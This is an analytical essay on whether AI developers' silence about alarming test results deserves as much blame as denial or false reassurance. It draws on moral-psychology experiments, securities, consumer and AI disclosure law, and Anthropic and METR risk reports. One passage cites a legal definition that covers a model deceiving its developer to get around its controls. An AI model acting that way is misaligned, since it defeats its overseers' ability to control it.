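In 2003 the psychologists Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes the choice. With the first airbag, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the airbag opening would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. In 10,000 serious accidents, that works out to 200 deaths with the first airbag and 101 with the second, including one caused by the airbag.

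More than two-thirds of participants chose the first car, accepting roughly double the risk of death to avoid a small chance that the airbag would kill them. Koehler and Gershoff called it a betrayal when something people trust to guard against a particular harm, such as an airbag, causes that harm. They called the wish to avoid this "betrayal aversion".

Some people also show betrayal aversion in other settings. In *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022), an experiment with 888 US residents, more than a third showed it, and it reduced vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%. It is debatable whether this aversion is an error. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), Koehler and Gershoff replied to a critic that the rule of thumb behind it may be sensible.

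The more relevant result from the 2003 experiments is about people with a duty to protect, since choosing a car isn't the same as blaming anyone. Aimone and colleagues report that participants saw a greater betrayal when a military officer committed treason than when an orchestra conductor did. People also tend to want harsher punishment for someone who commits a crime against those they were trusted to keep safe, such as a day care worker who abuses a child.

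A developer that publishes a figure for its safeguards asks for a similar kind of trust. Suppose a hospital reads on company B's card that the safeguards block 99% of misuse attempts, and decides it doesn't need its own monitoring. If someone then misuses the model, the hospital is harmed partly because it relied on a safety document, much like a person killed by an airbag. Company A's card, which leaves out the hazardous-task test, is more like an airbag that fails to open. By this analogy, betrayal gives people a reason to judge false reassurance more harshly than silence.

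The evidence is mixed on whether people feel less betrayed by a failure to protect. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, found that betrayal aversion weakened when the product's betrayal was an omission rather than an action. Caldeira, Albino and colleagues (2015), in *Influência da aversão à traição sobre o comportamento do consumidor*, ran a similar test with 154 students in Rio de Janeiro. Some students heard only that the second car was safer. Others also heard about a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill the driver by opening too hard, fail to open, or be pushed into the driver by another part of the car.

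All three warnings made students less keen on the safer car. On a 7-point scale, their preference for it fell by about 2.4 points when the airbag might kill the driver directly and by about 1.6 points when it might fail to open. The gap between those two wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.26), and Caldeira and colleagues concluded that the type of betrayal made no significant difference. But with fewer than 40 students per group on average, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the result is in the same direction as the American finding. It's reasonable to think that omissions soften the sense of betrayal somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

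Who is judging may matter too. Koehler and Gershoff found in 2011 that betrayal aversion also weakened when people chose for someone else, although Caldeira and colleagues found no such difference in a second experiment with 146 students. PWXL's customers were imagining their own illness and bill. Most people who hear that an AI developer hid a test result have lost nothing themselves, so they may feel much less betrayed than those customers did. The hospital that dropped its monitoring because of the 99% figure is in a position much more like the customers'.

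## The case that a duty to disclose removes the difference

The hospital has a complaint against company B because it relied on B's figure. It would have a similar complaint against company A if A had promised to publish its hazardous-task results and then didn't. On the third view, such a promise matters more than whether the developer spoke or kept quiet.

The experiments behind this view suggest fairly consistently that a duty to disclose makes silence look worse. It is less clear whether the duty makes silence look as bad as a lie, and the stories in the experiments involve friends, bosses and car sellers rather than AI companies. Law is also useful evidence, because courts and legislatures have had to decide when silence counts as a wrong, and they have given several different answers.

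### Friends, bosses and strangers

Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions*, ran three experiments with stories in which one person harms another, either through an act, such as lying, or through an equivalent omission, such as intentionally withholding the truth. They also varied whether the two people were friends or strangers, or whether one was the other's superior or equal. Participants judged the acts worse overall, and the gap was larger when the role of the person causing the harm carried little responsibility for the victim.

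One of the stories, as *Do no harm* (Baron, 1996) describes it, resembles a disclosure problem: someone selling a car fails to mention a potential fault. Participants thought this was worse when the buyer was a friend than when the buyer was a stranger. When the seller lied about the fault, they judged the lie almost equally bad whoever the buyer was. So friendship narrowed the gap between lying and staying silent by making silence seem worse. The argument about developers depends on a duty to disclose having this same effect, rather than making lies seem more forgivable.

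How far the gap closed is uncertain. Haidt writes in *Research and Publications by Jonathan Haidt* that the difference "goes away" when the role requires someone to look out for the other person. The abstract of the original paper makes the weaker claim that the difference was greater in low-responsibility roles, which is the safer reading. The gap may also have shrunk partly because of the rating scale. If participants already rated the lie to a stranger close to the worst available rating, they had little room to rate the lie to a friend as worse.

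Later research hasn't settled the matter. In their poster, Yeung and colleagues examined whether responsibility changes the size of omission bias across studies. The bias was stronger in one statistical model when nobody had clear responsibility for the victim, but a simpler model showed no significant difference. A machine-learning method ranked responsibility second in importance among five study features, behind whether participants judged one case or several. Yeung and colleagues called for larger replications of the classic findings, such as Haidt and Baron's experiments.

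According to Baron, the share of participants who show omission bias ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending on the story. The high figure comes from a story in which refusing to shoot one prisoner leads to the deaths of three others. The zero comes from unpublished data about someone who plans a crime with another person and then fails to prevent it. Like the planner, a developer that keeps quiet about a danger helped to create it. But building a useful product is very different from planning a crime, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on one unpublished result.

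### When the rules are equally strong

Willemsen and Reuter (2016) argue in *Is there really an omission effect?* that earlier experiments compared acts and omissions that broke different rules. John, the tennis player, breaks a strong rule against poisoning people when he recommends the dressing, but at most a weaker rule about warning a rival when he stays silent. People may therefore be responding to the strength of the rule rather than to the difference between acting and failing to act.

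Suppose a farmer tells one worker never to open a gate and tells another to close a second gate every evening. The first worker opens the first gate, the second worker leaves the second gate open, and in each case a sheep gets out and dies. Both workers broke equally clear instructions, so there is no obvious reason to think the first is worse.

When Willemsen and Reuter introduced equivalent norms in their experiments, the omission effect disappeared, even where the person foresaw and intended the harm. They conclude that the effect appears only in complex moral situations and is not a basic moral disposition. Their result is the best evidence that a duty could remove the difference entirely.

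Real disclosures are harder to equalise than gates, though. A developer that must publish its test results breaks the duty to disclose if it leaves one out, but if it publishes a false result, it breaks both that duty and the ordinary rule against lying. Unless people treat the two rules as one, lying involves an additional wrong. A duty to disclose should therefore shrink the gap between company A and company B, but under the rule account it won't necessarily eliminate the gap.

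The money game run by Handfield and colleagues partly tests this. If unequal rules explain the asymmetry, people who think it equally fair to punish acts and omissions should punish both to a similar degree. Across all the experiments, which involved 580 people, those players were the most willing to fine both. However, nobody in the game had agreed to rescue the victim, so the results show that people's fines correspond to their views about the rules, but not what effect an explicit duty would have.

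Handfield and colleagues also suggest why societies make more rules against acts than against omissions. When one person drops litter on a beach, everyone nearby could have picked it up, so it is easier to punish the person who dropped it. But often only the developer can disclose its private test results, so enforcing a rule against silence would mean watching only one party. Handfield and colleagues found only modest evidence that people punish in the more efficient way, so this is a better argument for having a legal duty than for predicting blame.

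### Why an expectation changes the judgment

A duty to disclose may remove the difference partly because people decide what counts as a cause by asking what should have happened. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) discusses the example of plants that die because nobody watered them. Everyone in the world failed to water them, but people don't blame everyone. Philosophers call this the selection problem. Handfield and colleagues summarise the experimental evidence using the example of Bob, who promised to water the plants. People tend to treat his failure as more of a cause than a stranger's because he broke a promise.

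The same is true of acts. If two people each take a pen from a cup and none are left, observers are more inclined to say that the one who broke a rule caused the shortage. This matters for the causal explanation of leniency because readers of a system card that omits the hazardous-task test may seem to mislead themselves, but if the developer had promised to report that test, they are more likely to see its silence as what misled them.

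Without an expectation, people may not notice an omission. Willemsen (2018) argues in *Omissions and expectation* that speakers of German, French, Italian and Polish count a friend's failure to come as an omission, but not anyone else's. English speakers use the word more loosely. Similarly, only someone who expected a test will notice that it is missing.

Expectations can weaken an asymmetry or even reverse it. The review by Feldman and colleagues describes research in which people usually associate more regret with a bad outcome from acting than with one from not acting. After an earlier loss, when people expect a decision-maker to act, that difference becomes much smaller, and sometimes inaction brings more regret. The parallel is loose because regret is an emotion about one's own choice, not a judgment of someone else's wrongdoing.

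The review distinguishes three sources of expectation: what someone has done before, what the situation or role calls for, and what other people do. Their effects on regret add up. If a developer published the test last time, its policy calls for publishing it, and its competitors all publish it, then not publishing it would go against all three expectations.

But Handfield and colleagues doubt that rarity alone makes an omission deserve punishment. They think the omission must break a rule about what people ought to do. If they are right, a developer that leaves out a test everyone else publishes will surprise readers, but won't attract much more blame unless readers also think it was obliged to publish.

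Roles can matter even when they don't match what each person did. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, gave 209 people a story about a company that installs a cheaper, longer-lasting part. In the harmful version, the part increases emissions and the characters involved say they don't care about the environment. The manager made the decision in some versions and the technician made it in others.

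Participants blamed the manager more than the technician in both cases, and blamed the manager just as much when the technician made the decision. In that case, they no longer saw a significant difference in how much each had caused the harm, so causation can't explain the extra blame. Willemsen and colleagues attribute it to what people expect of managers. This isn't a test of omissions, because the manager in the story wasn't silent. But it suggests that an AI company's leaders won't escape much blame by letting a junior employee decide to cut a test from the system card.

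### Does a developer have the right kind of duty?

Applied to AI, the argument starts from the claim that an omission looks milder when nobody expected the person to act. But a developer understands its model better than its readers do, holds the test results, and has promised to report on them, so readers are entitled to expect a report. People should therefore blame its silence about as much as a lie. The first claim has decent support. The others need more care because they don't all describe the same kind of duty.

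Knowing about a problem probably isn't enough to remove the difference. The car seller always knew about the fault and the buyer never did, yet participants were more lenient about not telling a stranger than about not telling a friend. Baron thinks they were wrong and that the seller should be responsible in both cases, having the information and being able to avoid the harm most easily. That is a good argument about what a developer owes its readers, but the participants' answers show that people don't automatically accept it.

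A promise is a better basis for a duty to disclose. Baron points out that he can sue his doctor for failing to alert him to a problem in his blood test, but not another doctor who happens to see the results on a table. His own doctor made an implicit promise by agreeing to take him on as a patient. The paint-shop experiments also suggest that promises matter, since most participants called Bob's silence a lie once he had explicitly agreed to keep Mary informed.

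Developers' promises are less personal than a doctor's and easier to change, because a company makes them in a published policy that is addressed to nobody in particular and that it can revise later. Silence about a result is also clearly a breach only if the promise covers that result, and a company that commits to publishing a risk report every few months hasn't committed to publishing every test.

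It's also unclear how many people know about these promises. Participants in the experiments learn of the relationship from the story itself, but the public has to find out some other way. California's legislators evidently knew, since the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. This finding shows what lawmakers expected, but not what a typical newspaper reader knows or expects.

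Someone who has never heard of system cards has no reason to see a missing test result as a broken promise, so the duty to disclose should first affect how researchers, regulators and journalists judge developers. Other people will mostly hear about a missing result through an accusation, and the accuser has a strong reason to mention the promise. If that's right, the public's leniency toward silence could fade once a dispute begins.

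Views about what people owe strangers also differ between countries. Baron reports a study with Joan Miller in which American and Indian students read about someone who needed a bone-marrow transplant and one of the few compatible donors. The Indian students were more likely to say the donor had to help, even when the patient lived on the other side of the world. The Americans thought the obligation grew considerably when the patient was the donor's cousin. AI developers publish for strangers around the world, some of whom may consider disclosure an obligation even if American readers consider it a courtesy.

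### What securities law does with silence

Law is evidence of the rules a society adopts on reflection, including whether it thinks a duty to speak makes silence equivalent to a lie. It can't measure public blame, because a statute reflects what legislators agreed to prohibit after argument, lobbying and amendment, and courts often decide cases on the wording of a rule.

The U.S. Supreme Court faced almost exactly that question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of around 3%. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell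 41%.

Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b–5(b), the main American rule against securities fraud. The rule bans untrue statements of material fact, meaning roughly facts that matter to a reasonable investor. It also bans leaving out facts needed to make "the statements made" not misleading. Moab argued that a separate regulation, Item 303, required Macquarie to disclose the sulfur cap as a known trend likely to affect its business.

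The Court ruled unanimously for Macquarie on this point. It held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. This is because a court has to identify a statement before it can ask whether a missing fact made it misleading.

Moab and the federal government replied that investors know the law requires companies to disclose such trends, so they take silence to mean that there is nothing to disclose. This argument is very close to the claim that a developer's duty to report turns its silence into a deception. The Court rejected the argument as inconsistent with the words "statements made", and held that a duty to disclose doesn't automatically make silence misleading under this rule.

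That is a setback for the strongest version of the third view, but a limited one, because the Court was interpreting one rule about fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can still punish companies that break Item 303, and investors can still sue if the missing information makes something the company did say misleading. Staying silent when disclosure is required is still a wrong, though a different one from lying, and different people can take the company to court for it.

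The rules for share offerings go further. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability if a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, "omit[s] to state a material fact required to be stated therein". Congress expressly covered silence here, and the Court treated the absence of similar words from Rule 10b–5(b) as significant. Being stricter about these documents also has a practical justification, since buyers of newly offered shares depend heavily on what the seller chooses to tell them, much as readers of a system card depend on the developer.

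These distinctions are hard to apply to a system card. Suppose company A publishes the results of 15 dangerous-capability tests and leaves out the hazardous-task test. This looks like a pure omission if the card describes the 15 as examples, but like a half-truth if it describes them as the company's assessment of the model's dangers, because readers will then assume that nothing alarming is missing. Companies usually present system cards as general accounts of a model's risks, so a lawyer could often find a sentence that the missing result makes misleading.

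### Consumer protection

American consumer law reaches a similar result in a different way. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the main federal statute, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. Under that test, a "representation, omission or practice" is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. On its face, the test applies to omissions just as it does to false claims.

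A year later the Commission narrowed it in a case about International Harvester, which had sold tractors that could spray hot fuel when someone opened the tank and had not warned owners effectively. The Commission accepted that half-truths are deceptive, and that silence can be too if it implies something false, such as that a product is fit for its ordinary use. But it declined to treat pure omissions as deceptive, partly because consumers can have many mistaken beliefs that the seller did nothing to create.

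Instead, it found the company's failure to warn unfair. Unfairness is a separate legal wrong that requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh. Under this approach, false reassurance and denial are deception if they mislead customers about something material. Silence about a dangerous capability could still be unlawful, but the case against it would depend much more on the harm.

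### California's SB 53

SB 53 comes closest to putting the third view into law. It prohibits developers of the largest models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban covers denial and false reassurance, and "misleading" should cover many half-truths. It doesn't mention omissions, so it doesn't apply to a developer that says nothing.

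Separate duties require large developers to disclose much of what they might otherwise leave out. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of "the results of those assessments". It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. If it redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

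The penalty section sets the same maximum civil penalty, $1 million per violation, for a large developer that doesn't publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, so a court could still treat a lie as worse than a missing report.

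In one respect, the law is more lenient towards false statements than towards failures to report. The ban on false statements exempts a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity doesn't protect a careless claim. The reporting duties have no equivalent exception. A developer that reasonably misjudges its safeguards and publishes the wrong figure therefore has a statutory defence, while one that innocently misses a reporting deadline has to rely on the attorney general's leniency or a small penalty.

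That exception was a late addition to the bill. A California Assembly committee analysis lists it among the amendments, which also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed the definition of some reportable incidents to cases that result in harm.

In this version of the example, each of the invented companies has revenue above $500 million and a model large enough for the law to apply, and the hazardous tasks involve building biological weapons that could kill more than 50 people.

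- Company A, which left out the hazardous-task test, has broken the law if the test was part of an assessment under its framework. If it ran the test as a side project, it may not have.
- Company B, which claimed 99% when its own results showed 90%, has made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. It knew the true figure, so the good-faith exception won't help.
- Company C, which denied that the model had crossed the danger threshold, has made a false statement about the risk itself, and probably about following its framework as well.

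The law therefore treats A much like B and C only if A's test falls within a reporting duty. Its incident rules wouldn't cover A either, because discovering that a model is dangerous isn't a "critical safety incident". That term covers only a few serious events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

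Silence may still sometimes be the safer choice. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is more plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, than for the results that a developer has to summarise when it releases a model.

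### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York was still considering its own bill when California's governor signed SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026), compared with 15 days in California. A developer that doesn't report an incident will therefore be in breach much sooner in New York.

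The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could notice a test the company left out of its system card, whereas a reporting deadline works only if someone knows there was something to report.

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit about omissions. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models for ignoring a formal request for information or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This covers an answer that leaves out an alarming result as well as a false denial or reassurance. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can fine negligent as well as intentional violations, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover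 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the limit would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

| Rule | Silence | Denial and false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b–5(b), securities fraud | Not covered, unless it makes a statement misleading | Covered if material to investors |
| Section 11(a), share offerings | Covered if the company had to state the fact | Covered if material |
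| US consumer law | Usually a question of unfairness, which depends on the harm | Covered as deception if material to consumers |
| California's SB 53 | Covered where the developer has a duty to report | Covered, with a good-faith exception |
| EU AI Act | Covered if an answer to the Commission is incomplete, or if the provider doesn't answer | Covered in answers to the Commission |

The European duty mostly requires developers to inform the regulator, as does California's duty to report on models used internally, and California keeps those reports confidential. A developer can therefore tell the authorities everything they ask for, including a result it leaves out of its public system card. Officials would have no complaint about the omission, but a reader who later learned of the result might feel as misled as if the developer had told nobody.

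## Whether understated danger and overstated safety are separate wrongs

Company C's model completes 60% of the hazardous tasks, but the company published the claim that "the model is below our threshold". This claim understates a capability, because readers will think the model completes fewer than half the tasks. It also overstates safety, because readers will conclude that the model doesn't need the stronger protections that crossing the threshold would trigger. The company can't correct one error without correcting the other.

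This is the first point on which the three positions disagree. If people are lenient only towards silence, they will not excuse the denial however it is described, because publishing it is an act. If what counts is a duty to disclose, a false finding in a required document is a serious breach under any description. But anyone who thinks people condemn concealment more than self-praise has to decide which of the two the denial is. It should attract severe blame if described as hiding a danger, but might pass as ordinary marketing if described as a flattering claim about the company's own product.

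The two descriptions are hard to separate because most readers want to know how much harm to expect, which depends on both the capability and the safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the invented model. The safeguards stop 900, and if the other 100 succeed as often as the model did on the test, about 60 of them get what they want. Someone who believes company B's card, with the true 60% and the false claim that safeguards block 99%, expects 6. Someone who believes company C's denial and knows the true safeguard figure expects fewer than 50. Company A is honest about its safeguards but leaves out the test, so its readers have to guess the capability, and if they guess 10% they expect 10. All of these readers expect too little harm, whether they are wrong about the capability or the safeguards.

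### What critics usually dispute

Developers publish capability results largely to support claims about safety. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a comparison of how developers report chemical and biological tests, describes the results as "providing evidence for safety claims". So a critic who thinks the results don't support a safety claim is usually objecting to both understated danger and overstated safety.

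AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is the broadest version of this complaint, covering OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main charge is that the companies report test scores that often look strong, then conclude that the model isn't too dangerous without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. It also says the companies under-elicit their models, meaning they don't try hard enough to get the best performance out of them. This makes the scores too low, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

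*new website analyzing ai companies model evals* gives OpenAI's o3 as one example. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have put them over its High threshold. It reported four biology tests. On one, o3's score left little room to measure further improvement, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why those scores put o3 just below the threshold or what scores would have put it above.

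OpenAI published the scores, so this isn't silence. It isn't clearly a denial either, because nobody has shown that OpenAI's own evidence put the model over the threshold, and "on the cusp" is a fairly strong warning. The criticism is that readers can't check the most important step. Similarly, Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The critic thought Anthropic had under-elicited the model on at least one test, and probably more. If so, Anthropic was wrong about a capability in a claim meant entirely to reassure.

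### Cases that do come apart

Some misstatements concern only danger or only safety. The clearest real example of an overstated safeguard involves filters that Anthropic runs to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), between May 2025 and April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate models. About 50,000 people had access. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so finding a suspicious conversation required going back to the raw transcripts.

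Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while this gap was open, rated the risk as very low. In August, Anthropic changed the February rating to low and explained that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Its later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. The error was entirely about the protections and did not understate what the models could do. It also seems to have been an oversight, whereas company B decided to publish 99% when it had 90% on file.

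A developer can also be candid about a capability and still leave readers with the wrong idea about the threshold. Between the two reports, Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold from AI that can "significantly help" dangerous people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in the August report that its models may give such people significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Both statements can be true, but a reader who remembers the old wording and hears only that the models are below the threshold will think they are less capable than Anthropic believes. thezvi found the new wording reasonable for the main scenario but worried that it ignores other routes to a weapon.

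Real examples of company A's conduct, describing safeguards accurately but leaving out a test, are much harder to find. This is little evidence of how common they are, because a missing test usually comes to light only if an insider or an outside reviewer with access mentions it, while a false figure remains in the report for someone to check. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Outsiders can notice those gaps because every report should include that information, but they have no list of the tests a company ran to compare with its report.

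### Misleading with true statements

Half-truths blur the categories further, because every sentence is accurate and only the selection misleads. American securities law treats half-truths much like false statements. It is less clear whether ordinary people do, and that may depend on whether they are deceiving or being deceived.

Rogers, Zeckhauser, Gino and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, studied the use of true statements to create a false impression, mostly in negotiations. People who did this tended to defend themselves by pointing out that their statements were true. The people they misled focused more on the false impression, and thought the tactic especially unethical when it was used to answer a direct question. Developers volunteer most of what is in a system card, so a selective card may attract somewhat less blame than a selective answer to a regulator's question about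 the same test.

In the medical survey described earlier, most respondents judged a lie either worse than a half-truth or equivalent to it, in about equal numbers. Philosophers are similarly divided. The traditional view, which goes back to Augustine, Aquinas and Kant, is that lying is worse than other kinds of deception, for instance because people have a right to the truth of what someone asserts. The opposing view is that only the intention and the resulting false belief matter.

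*The Deceiving Game* (Cohen and Zultan, 2021) studies what people do when they can profit from deception. In the game, a computer picks one of two urns. One holds three blue balls and two orange, and the other holds the reverse. An investor with 100 points decides how many to bet that the urn is the mostly blue one. A consultant, who earns whatever the investor bets, sees three balls from the urn, always including at least one of each colour. If two of the three are blue, the bet has a two in three chance of winning. If two are orange, the chance is one in three, and the consultant has a reason to mislead the investor.

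Some consultants could mislead the investor only by lying, with the message "I saw two blue balls". Others could send only "I saw blue" or "I saw orange". Both messages are always true, but the first suggests that most of the balls were blue. A third group could mislead only by placing a small bet of their own for the investor to see. The "I saw blue" message is like a system card that reports only the easier tasks, since the sender did see what it describes.

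The first experiment used 139 economics students. After seeing mostly orange balls, 64.6% of those who could deceive only by lying did so, compared with 51.1% of those who could use a true but misleading message and 56.8% of those who could place a bet. The differences could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.41), but they don't suggest that people were more reluctant to lie. In a laboratory version with 168 people and repeated rounds, participants lied and misled with the truth at practically identical rates.

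In the first experiment, investors bet 30.5 points more after the explicit claim to have seen two blue balls than after its opposite. For the vaguer "I saw blue", the difference was 39.3 points. The gap between those two figures was also within chance, and in the laboratory investors again trusted the two messages about equally. If people read system cards in a similar way, a card that reports only the easier tasks could mislead them about as much as a false statement that the model is below the threshold.

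Cohen and Zultan argue that their results count against the traditional view. But the players didn't rate how wrong anyone's conduct was, and the instructions avoided words like "deception". Someone might lie for a few points in a game and still condemn a company for lying. The experiment gives a reason to treat half-truths and lies as roughly equally harmful, but leaves open whether they are equally blameworthy.

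### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Real statements can be hard to classify. For example, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's policy that has two conditions. The company must observe or expect that its models are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in computing power. Anthropic had updated this threshold since its February report.

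In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR had read both the public and private versions of the report, along with other internal data. These conclusions are compatible because a company sets an early warning to go off before the danger arrives, and research can speed up a great deal while people still control what gets built.

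The private version was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

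A defender of Anthropic could reasonably argue that the public sentence was accurate. The company's best guess was below two, it thought the truth was probably lower still, and it published that guess. It also didn't hide the general direction. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research, and "not yet" was a hint that the company was getting closer.

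But the sentence left out how close the factor was to 2, which is what a careful reader would most want to know. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fits both 1.2 and 1.97, and only 1.97 is close enough to the threshold to worry about. The public sentence also lacked the hedging in the private text. And since the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, a company just under 2 and speeding up might meet the threshold without having reached 2.

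"Half-truth" seems the best label. "Denial" would be too strong, because Anthropic's evidence didn't show that it had passed two. Someone who reads "not yet" as "nearly" will think even "half-truth" is unfair.

METR's findings about October don't settle what was true in July. In a wider study published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current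 acceleration.

Brinsa also notes METR's caution that the later increase could look larger because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained period, so the ratio relevant to the threshold could be lower than 1.9. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, nevertheless read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

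Anthropic's position changed within three months of the August report. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on X to METR's wider study. By Brinsa's account, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. That is a fair defence of a vague answer, but a weaker defence of "not yet", which is a definite one.

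Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have resolved the disagreement either.

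### The opposite problem in February

METR's complaint about the February report was almost the reverse. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but not with Anthropic's argument for that rating. It would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

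The weak point was a survey of staff who used the model. According to METR, the capability finding rested mainly on the answers of 16 people, because most of the autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative. Even if those 16 were a random sample and all had answered that the model could not do the job, the survey could not have ruled out that about 17% of their colleagues would have disagreed. METR also criticised how Anthropic had framed the questions and how few answers people could choose from. The argument also left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating it fully, which became so important by August.

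Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Taken literally, this is a false reassurance, but it involves only one answer and looks accidental.

| Passage | Closest label | Why a reader might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| February: very low risk from automated research | False reassurance, because the evidence was too thin | METR agreed with the rating on other grounds |
| February: a missing survey answer counted as negative | A false statement that understates capability | It was one answer, and probably a mistake |
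| February: very low risk, with the filters off for contractors | False reassurance | Anthropic seems not to have considered the gap |
| August: research "not yet" twice as fast | Half-truth | Anthropic's central estimate was below two |
| August: novel-weapons threshold not met | Accurate | The old wording might have given a different answer |

The label fits the first row awkwardly. Anthropic claimed more safety than its published evidence supported, but METR thought the claim was true. Readers who care mainly about harm will find little to blame, since nobody who believed the rating was misled about the risk. But the claim may trouble those who use these reports to judge whether a developer can be trusted more than the August sentence does, because such a weak argument could just as easily have supported a false conclusion.

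### How far wording could move blame

When one statement has two accurate descriptions, the description that people hear may affect how much they blame the developer. For example, accurate figures on the speed of Anthropic's research can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on the description.

Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers' labour would have to speed up about ten times to double the pace of progress. Better models come from both more computing power and better methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of two to three times. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers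 use up the easy ones. A developer could therefore describe the same situation as research that is "about twice as fast" or as researchers who work ten times faster.

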